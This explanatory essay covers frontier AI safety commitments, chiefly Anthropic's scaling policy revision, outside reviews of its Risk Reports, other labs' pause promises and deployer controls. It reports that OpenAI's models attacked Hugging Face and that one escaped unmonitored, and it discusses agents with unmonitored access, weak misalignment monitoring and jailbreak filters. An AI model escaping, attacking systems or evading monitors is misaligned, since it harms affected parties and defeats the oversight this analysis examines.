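The checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose A has a probability *q* of catching B in time if B secretly continues. If A catches B, both go back to racing and B gets 1. If not, B gets 4. On average, cheating gives B

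4(1 − q) + 1·q = 4 − 3q

Honest pausing gives B 3, so B does better by pausing than by cheating if *q*, the chance of detection, is above one third. If *q* is only 10%, cheating gives B an expected 3.7, and the agreement will probably fail.

Even perfect checks won't help if B prefers a race to a joint pause. B might think the danger is exaggerated, or be slightly behind and hope to catch up. If B values a joint pause at 0.5 and a race at 1, it will refuse any agreement. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026, thinks the real industry includes companies like B, close behind the leaders, that would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, getting everyone to stop would take something they can't refuse, such as a law.

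### Anthropic's promise and its escape clause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had adequate safeguards.

The promise always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, required only that a competitor with weaker safeguards had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds or was about to. In that case Anthropic would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. As Williams and Freund point out, the wider exception, which was in a footnote,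 made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it gave the same reason as for weakening its security goals, that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. It said this situation had not arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
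|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the escape clause applied | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements for two levels ahead | Plans for the next level only, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| A model that can do a junior researcher's job | Written case that Anthropic had made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
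| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Part of the requirements | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which isn't binding |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a way for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether the company follows its procedures.

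A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that is significantly riskier. It describes the dangers and the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the responsible officer normally approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, must also approve it.

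The Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. They include recording and analysing all critical activity in its AI development, and making its own testers better at finding ways round its filters than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic will report whether it meets these goals, and says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't reach them.

### When Anthropic would still delay

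Version 3.0 still includes two promises to delay. They apply to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but this doesn't necessarily involve a delay.

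A delay hurts Anthropic least in these two situations. Neither is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

The promise to match careful competitors resembles the conditional pause in the example with A and B, but it is easier to escape. Any one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. The promise also applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about other companies' safeguards, which Karnofsky says is very hard to get. Companies often can't tell how capable their competitors' internal models are. Without a system for checking, the promise may never take effect.

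### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had argued for the change since February 2025. He helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to give regulators tested practices to adopt, and to build agreement about the risks.

One of his reasons was that the threat of a long pause pressured Anthropic to conclude that its models hadn't reached the next thresholds. He felt similar pressure to conclude that the safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow as models approached the thresholds.

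The evidence is also rarely clear enough for a simple rule. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping amateurs build weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in this position can neither show that its model is safe nor persuade governments or competitors that it is dangerous. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

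Karnofsky also objects that a rigid promise can direct effort to the wrong work. Anthropic set its requirements by asking what would make the risk low, not what its staff could achieve. The policy worked well when staff could achieve what it required. To make its models resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to give forbidden answers), Anthropic needed researchers to build filters, engineers to run them cheaply, outside hosting partners to use them, and someone to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He believes the policy got all these people to cooperate, and that the filters would have been weaker without it.

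Anthropic achieved this success while its promise to pause was in force, which partly counts against dropping the promise. Karnofsky replies that the possibility of a pause wasn't what motivated people. Staff knew that the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal and that failure would be embarrassing and could affect performance reviews. The Roadmap keeps those pressures. He accepts that nobody yet knows whether they will be enough, and the real test will be a goal that Anthropic can meet only by delaying a product.

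### What the promise was worth

Many people thought the promise was binding. One critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees said the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Others say people made career decisions because of the promise, though Karnofsky has seen few specific examples. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding.

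Anthropic therefore had some of the benefits of a binding promise for more than two years and withdrew the promise before it had to pause. That doesn't show Anthropic planned to do so, but it fits the claim that companies accept controls more readily while complying takes little sacrifice.

Another possible remedy for the distorted judgement that worries Karnofsky is to let an outsider decide when a model has crossed a threshold. An evaluator who loses nothing from a pause has less reason to conclude that a model is below the threshold. Karnofsky supports outside review but says it is hard to find experts with no close ties to Anthropic. The company also can't easily answer unfair criticism in public if the evidence is secret.

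Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed a lot of important information from the public version. Anthropic's leaders decide whether both conditions apply. Even when review is required, the reviewer only comments on the report and can't stop a release.

Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, reacted negatively to the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that each release added little risk. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

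They still see a real loss in weakening the promise to pause, because a company gives up so much by pausing that others would take it seriously as a warning. A company could conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is unacceptably high and still defend releasing the model, and they doubt this would cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their promises without publishing similar reports.

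Williams and Freund suggest several easy commitments that Anthropic could have added. Besides guaranteeing staff or money for the Roadmap's goals, it could have required board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability. It could also have promised to work with independent reviewers, which might encourage someone to set up the organisations that Anthropic says are missing.

Anthropic's omission of a board vote and guaranteed staffing fits a reluctance to lose discretion better than a concern about losing ground to competitors. A board vote might take an afternoon, so no competitor would gain months from it, but it would let the board overrule the chief executive. Guaranteed staffing would limit how leaders could use their people.

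### What the Risk Reports revealed

The new reports do contain admissions that Anthropic could have avoided. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. According to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological weapons requests.

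In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses other disclosures, including a case in which AI agents had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources. These admissions support Karnofsky's view that a company can be more open when a bad result doesn't force it to stop.

In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that Anthropic's first Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

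In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This reassurance will weaken as the models improve, so it is little evidence about the situation that a pause commitment is for.

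Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

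METR had much more access in November, when it published two further assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause months earlier, so the promise can't explain why the two organisations judged the threshold differently. A threshold can be hard to assess even when crossing it no longer requires a pause. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

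Outsiders can't settle the question, because they can't see most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal means readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

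### How other companies changed their promises

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set fairly firm limits. The company would release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards, and would continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. In April 2025, it added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk.

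Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model was approaching a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep the model within its limits. In the February 2025 version, it wrote instead that its response "may involve" a pause.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model at the highest risk level if it couldn't reduce the risk. But the framework's "uniquely enable" condition meant a competitor's similar model might remove the obligation. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has since retreated from the pledge.

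The changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind came before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, so that version didn't start the retreat. But Anthropic had adopted its wider escape clause before either company's changes. It is unclear whether the companies copied one another or responded separately to the same competition.

### Proposals for shared limits

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, though not to stop completely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up.

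Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a general slowdown can help whoever is ahead. But, as Karnofsky has argued, an offer to stop racing is more credible from the leader than from a company that is losing.

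*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sorts the principles into five groups, including outside testing, evaluators who work inside companies with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. A law could bind a company like B in the earlier example, which would refuse any voluntary agreement.

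On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI had by then paused some of its own training twice.

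This would work like a pause commitment that several companies make together, so they would need a way to measure when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual words probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

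(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. In practice, models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

The measure is attractive because an outside tester could calculate it for any model, using text the developer had never seen. It would also be more precise than most of what companies now publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outsiders first need to produce and publish much more evidence about what the models can do and how companies manage them.

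On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the OpenAI proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to manipulate. For example, a developer could make a model worse at predicting ordinary text without reducing its dangerous abilities.

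Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. This can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. The limit could therefore encourage the training they had just slowed.

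A limit on the computing power used for training would have gaps too. Kaplan wrote that better methods had contributed more than anything else to recent progress, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Outside estimates of the computing power used had usually been too high, so competitors would have trouble checking whether a company was keeping to the limit.

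In the example with A and B, a joint pause holds only if each company has more than a one-in-three chance of catching the other in time. If they agreed to limit perplexity alone, B could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, and A's tests might show no change.

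## What organisations that use AI put in place

A travel company that answers customers' emails with an AI model is a deployer, so its controls are the choices it makes about everything around the model. It has no say in whether the model's developer pauses, and it usually can't change the model.

If the company wants the system to handle refund requests, it decides whether the system sends replies or only drafts them for staff, whether it can read one customer's booking or the whole database, including passport numbers, and whether it can pay out money. The company also chooses who checks the replies, what to log and how to switch the system off. To switch it off properly, staff have to cancel its access to the payment software as well as close the chat window, and then answer the emails by hand.

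Limits on access are the most dependable of these controls because they hold however badly the model behaves. If the payment software rejects refunds above £50 and stops after 20 a day, a fraudster who tricks the model can take at most £1,000 a day. Training staff to notice strange replies does not cap the losses.

The supplier controls the rest. The company can write instructions for the model or switch to another supplier's, but it can't retrain the model, and the supplier may replace it with a version that behaves differently.

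A company also can't restrict or switch off a system it doesn't know about. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, while 55% of employees said they used it for work or education. The figures come from different surveys, and the second includes people who use AI only to study, but the gap still suggests that many staff use tools their employer hasn't counted. An inventory is therefore a sensible place to start.

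### Policies are more common than inventories

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, has the widest count of controls at organisations that use AI. It covers what 2,972 mostly large companies had published about their AI. Some of these companies also develop AI.

| What the company says it has | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
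| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| AI training for staff | 31% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Structured training across the whole company | 12% |
| An AI ethics committee | 3.8% |
| A register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| A way for staff to complain about AI | 2.3% |

Most of this fits the claim that organisations adopt visible, undemanding controls first. Ethics committees are an exception, since hardly any company reports having one even though they are easy to set up and advertise. Perhaps many boards think their own oversight makes a separate committee unnecessary.

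The figure for registers is probably far too low, because the researchers counted only what companies had explicitly disclosed, and a register is an internal list that few companies would think of publishing. Surveys that question organisations privately give a better estimate.

The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 17% of businesses using AI had any policy on it. Only 5% had a written one, although the share was 56% among large businesses. (The survey's summary gives 17% as the share without a policy, which contradicts its detailed results.) Of the businesses with a policy, 62% (about 11% of all businesses using AI) said it covered which data and files AI could access. A rule about access is weaker than a technical limit. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) found that staff training was the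 most common operational response to AI.

The evidence on shutdown and independent checks comes from organisations with something to sell. ISACA, a professional association that sells training and certificates to IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in these fields. According to ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 32% believed they could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, 7% thought it would take longer, and 56% didn't know. BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents to the same poll said their organisation had a formal AI policy.

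The 32% figure is only slightly lower than the 38%, but it reflects a belief about how long a shutdown would take in an emergency rather than a document that already exists. Nobody can be sure how long a shutdown takes until they have tried one.

Companies that sell AI compliance services report larger gaps. In a survey of 525 Americans who work in AI governance by the audit firm Schellman, 57% said their organisation had a formal policy and 44% said it had procedures for AI incidents (Mitchell, 2026, *Schellman finds AI governance gap amid regulatory pressure*). In Arctera's survey of 500 decision-makers in finance, healthcare and energy, 55% had introduced policies, training and review steps, but only 19% could prove how staff had handled AI-assisted messages and decisions (Compare the Cloud, 2026, *78% of organisations expect AI communications risk to rise*).

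The accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 78% of nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders weren't fully confident of passing an outside audit of their AI governance within 90 days, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many had ever had such an audit.

In all these surveys, policies are more common than the harder controls, but the gap ranges from 6 percentage points in ISACA's poll to 36 in Arctera's. Arctera sells software for the control it found missing, the recording and archiving of business communications.

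### Why deployers like human review

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets the goals and reviews overall results. In the ISACA poll, 36% said humans approved most AI actions beforehand, 26% said they reviewed a selection afterwards, and 20% didn't know what their organisation did.

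Human review is attractive because it needs no new technology and customers easily understand it. The organisation can keep using the system, and if something goes wrong, there is a person to hold responsible. Human review can also make an otherwise restricted use legal. European data protection law, for example, limits significant decisions "based solely" on automated processing.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Some call only for a human to be involved, while others are stricter, such as Washington State's requirement for "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition. But the documents rarely cite evidence that people can do this job, and Green concludes from research on people working with algorithms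 that they mostly can't do it reliably.

Green's second objection is that the requirement can make matters worse. An agency that would reject a faulty algorithm used on its own might accept it because a caseworker will check the results. If the caseworker can't spot the errors, the agency has adopted a bad tool and given a junior employee the blame for its mistakes.

### When reviewers catch mistakes

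*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside a suggestion that appeared to come from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
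| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The table compares good advice with bad advice and has no results for radiologists working without advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising accuracy. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, bad advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, so the problem may be how people treat advice in general.

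*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who were paid to work fast and had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Dratsch and colleagues also tested experts on such tasks but found a large effect, so expertise does not always prevent automation bias.

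The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. A deployer is likely to get fewer corrections if staff must fill in a form to overrule the system but can accept its answer with one click.

Reviewers can also ignore a system that might help them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky followed a risk tool's recommendations at first and then drifted back to their old habits.

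*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on how to keep people from relying on an AI system's wrong answers. They rely on them less if they have to make their own decision before seeing the system's, but a reviewer who does this for every case saves little time by using the system. Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Otherwise, they can make people trust the system more than they should.

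A weak reviewer may add little. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer catches 20 of the errors but also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19 new errors. The organisation has paid someone to check 1,000 decisions and still has 49 errors. A reviewer who caught 40 errors and wrongly overturned only five decisions would leave 15 errors.

An organisation can test how well its human reviewers work by adding cases with known answers to their queue, much as hospitals send staff fake phishing emails. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs direct testing because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. Green wants government agencies to go further and publish evidence that review works, then get public approval, before they use an algorithm for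 important decisions.

Human review can be an easy control or a demanding one. Adding a manager's signature to a form takes little effort and changes nothing about the product. It takes much more effort to give that manager enough time, the underlying records and permission to overrule the system.

### A hiring law that employers can opt out of

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen people for jobs or promotion with certain automated tools to hire an independent auditor every year, publish the audit results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

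The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing that figure, so compliance might not make hiring fairer. The city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

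*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in the city at the time, and these accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

The figures are consistent with widespread disobedience but can't establish it, because the law covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets any of these conditions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties because one says its managers give the score less weight.

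When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. If the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, 18 audits would be a rate of 90%, but if it covered 200, the rate would be 9%.

An employer can also stay outside the law's scope by having human managers play the main part in each decision, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains. Human review, which Green criticises for making weak tools acceptable, can therefore also exempt those tools from an audit.

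Employers have a good reason to use this freedom. A bad result could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, which might cost more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. So the published audits may be mostly the favourable ones, although the researchers couldn't prove this.

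The city did little to challenge employers' judgements. In a December 2025 audit of the law's first two years, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. State auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

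The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's statement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The department also relied on complaints, but candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know screened them. The city has the same weakness in its own offices, and a later state audit criticised it for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

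The law led some employers to stop using the tools altogether, an effect that the count of audits does not include. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports such cases, and one employer that replied to the researchers had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. This is elimination, the top level of the workplace hierarchy of controls. It is unclear whether this made hiring fairer, because nobody has to audit the human recruiters who took over.

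### Chatbots and children

Character.AI sells a service that lets people talk to invented characters. It began with its own models and said in 2024 that it would make more use of models from other companies. In October that year, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters.

The company announced new safety measures the same week. They included a clearer reminder that the characters weren't real people, a notice after an hour's use and a pop-up with a suicide helpline. After families in Texas also sued, it introduced a separate model for teenagers. In March 2025 it added a weekly email that told parents how long their child had spent on the service and with which characters. The email didn't include the content of the conversations, and parents received it only if the teenager signed them up.

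In October 2025, Character.AI announced that from 25 November it would no longer let under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. By then, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it and six other companies to provide information about chatbots' effects on children, and two senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

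A notice helps only if a lonely or distressed teenager acts on it, and the weekly email helps only if a parent receives it and guesses that something is wrong. Ending the conversations protects a child even if neither happens, provided the company can tell who is a child. Some teenagers lie about their age, so the company said it would also introduce age checks. Teenagers who enjoyed the service harmlessly lose these conversations too, and nobody yet knows how much harm the restriction has prevented.

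A California law signed the same month requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Character.AI's restriction went further, but it may have cost the company less than it seems to have, since its chief executive said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. The order of events fits the claim about easy controls, because the measures that left the product mostly intact came first and the restriction followed about a year later.

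### When a policy and training are enough

Most organisations that use AI do not face risks like Character.AI's. In the UK government survey, the most common use of AI was looking up information, and only 5% of businesses using AI had any automated decision-making. ONS found that only 10% of businesses with ten or more employees that used AI used it extensively.

A florist who drafts a newsletter with a chatbot probably needs only a rule against pasting in customers' details and a habit of checking prices before sending. The florist doesn't need an ethics committee or a shutdown drill, because they read everything the system writes, can correct a mistake with an apology, and haven't given the system any power to act. Those conditions no longer hold once a tool can spend money, change records or decide who gets an interview, and training staff is then a poor substitute for limiting what the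 tool can do.

Small organisations also have few people to do the work. About 18% of British firms with 100 to 249 employees told the ONS that a lack of expertise had prevented or delayed their use of AI. According to *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*, by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, the smallest firms lag behind in tracking problems. Among the companies that the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO studied, 16.4% of the largest reported independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6% of the smallest. But Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy Report 2026* found that large organisations in Ireland were no further ahead than smaller ones on AI policy.

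Even large organisations depend on their AI suppliers. Most employers covered by Local Law 144 lease their hiring tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can examine the software or the data behind it. The law still puts every duty on the employer. Suppliers also add AI to products that a company already uses. In the UK government survey, 57% of large businesses using AI had it built into existing systems such as Microsoft 365, so an update can add a tool that nobody in the company has assessed.

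Suppliers could make the stronger controls easier to adopt. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 74% of British businesses had network firewalls and 73% restricted administrator rights, while only 19% had run cyber security training or awareness activities. This suggests that businesses don't always prefer training to technical limits. The technical limits are probably more common because firewalls and account restrictions come with ordinary computers and office software, so businesses don't have to design them.

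AI has no such head start. Only 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering it had security practices for its risks. If the supplier delivered the travel company's system with payments turned off, someone at the company would have to decide to turn them on, and could set the £50 limit at the same time.

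## What has made companies adopt costly controls

Companies sometimes adopt controls that are expensive or delay their products. Anthropic spends extra computing power to filter conversations about weapons, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Each company acted under some pressure, and different kinds of pressure seem to lead companies to accept different drawbacks.

### Anthropic's filters

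Since May 2025, Anthropic has used filters to check conversations with its most capable models for help with chemical and biological weapons. In Anthropic's tests, an early version cut the share of successful jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But it also required 23.7% more computing power and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, most of them presumably harmless.

Besides building the filters, Anthropic had to get several departments and its outside hosting partners to cooperate. For example, engineers had to refit the filters whenever the systems that serve customers changed, and someone had to decide which customers to exempt. According to Karnofsky, the people involved had different managers, priorities, and ideas about what was dangerous.

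This kind of work fails easily because one department can undo what the others have done. If six departments each have an 80% chance of doing their part, all six will succeed only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If a strict requirement raises each department's chance to 97%, the overall success rate rises to about 83%.

Anthropic's safety policy contained such a requirement, a standard for resisting jailbreaks that applied once a model might help amateurs make these weapons. One executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, took part in decisions across the company that could affect the filters and met regularly with people from many departments. Karnofsky, who advised this officer, says researchers prioritized the filters largely because of the policy.

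He may be right, but he also helped develop the idea of such policies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were also using filters by the summer of 2025, though only OpenAI published similar evidence that they worked. All of these companies had written at least a draft framework by then, so their behavior doesn't show what a company without one would have done.

Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether the filters deserved so much energy. He doesn't count weapons made by amateurs among the very worst dangers from AI, although he expects the experience to help Anthropic defend against misuse later. A written standard can get a difficult control built even if another control would have done more good.

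He also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose. This seems most likely with requirements staff can't meet, such as the policy's old goal of protecting models from the strongest states.

Anthropic spent money and staff time on the filters, which also frustrated some customers. The filters did little to limit the discretion of its leaders, who could still release Claude Opus 4 once the filters were running.

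### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, a few weeks after disclosing that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. It had resumed some of this work, but its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI also required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20% to the computing power a monitored model needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI already had monitors in July but hadn't run them on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The accident therefore changed the company's view of whether monitoring was worth the extra computing power.

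OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons both the accident and early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at that threshold while it is still in development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Outsiders can't tell whether the accident or this written requirement would have been enough alone.

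OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training came at an awkward time for the business. 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the company's quarterly revenue had grown 18% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion and some investors were disappointed. This makes the pause look more like a real sacrifice. But 刘 also quotes online commenters who suspected that companies might use safety as an excuse when training runs were going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these reasons is behind a pause.

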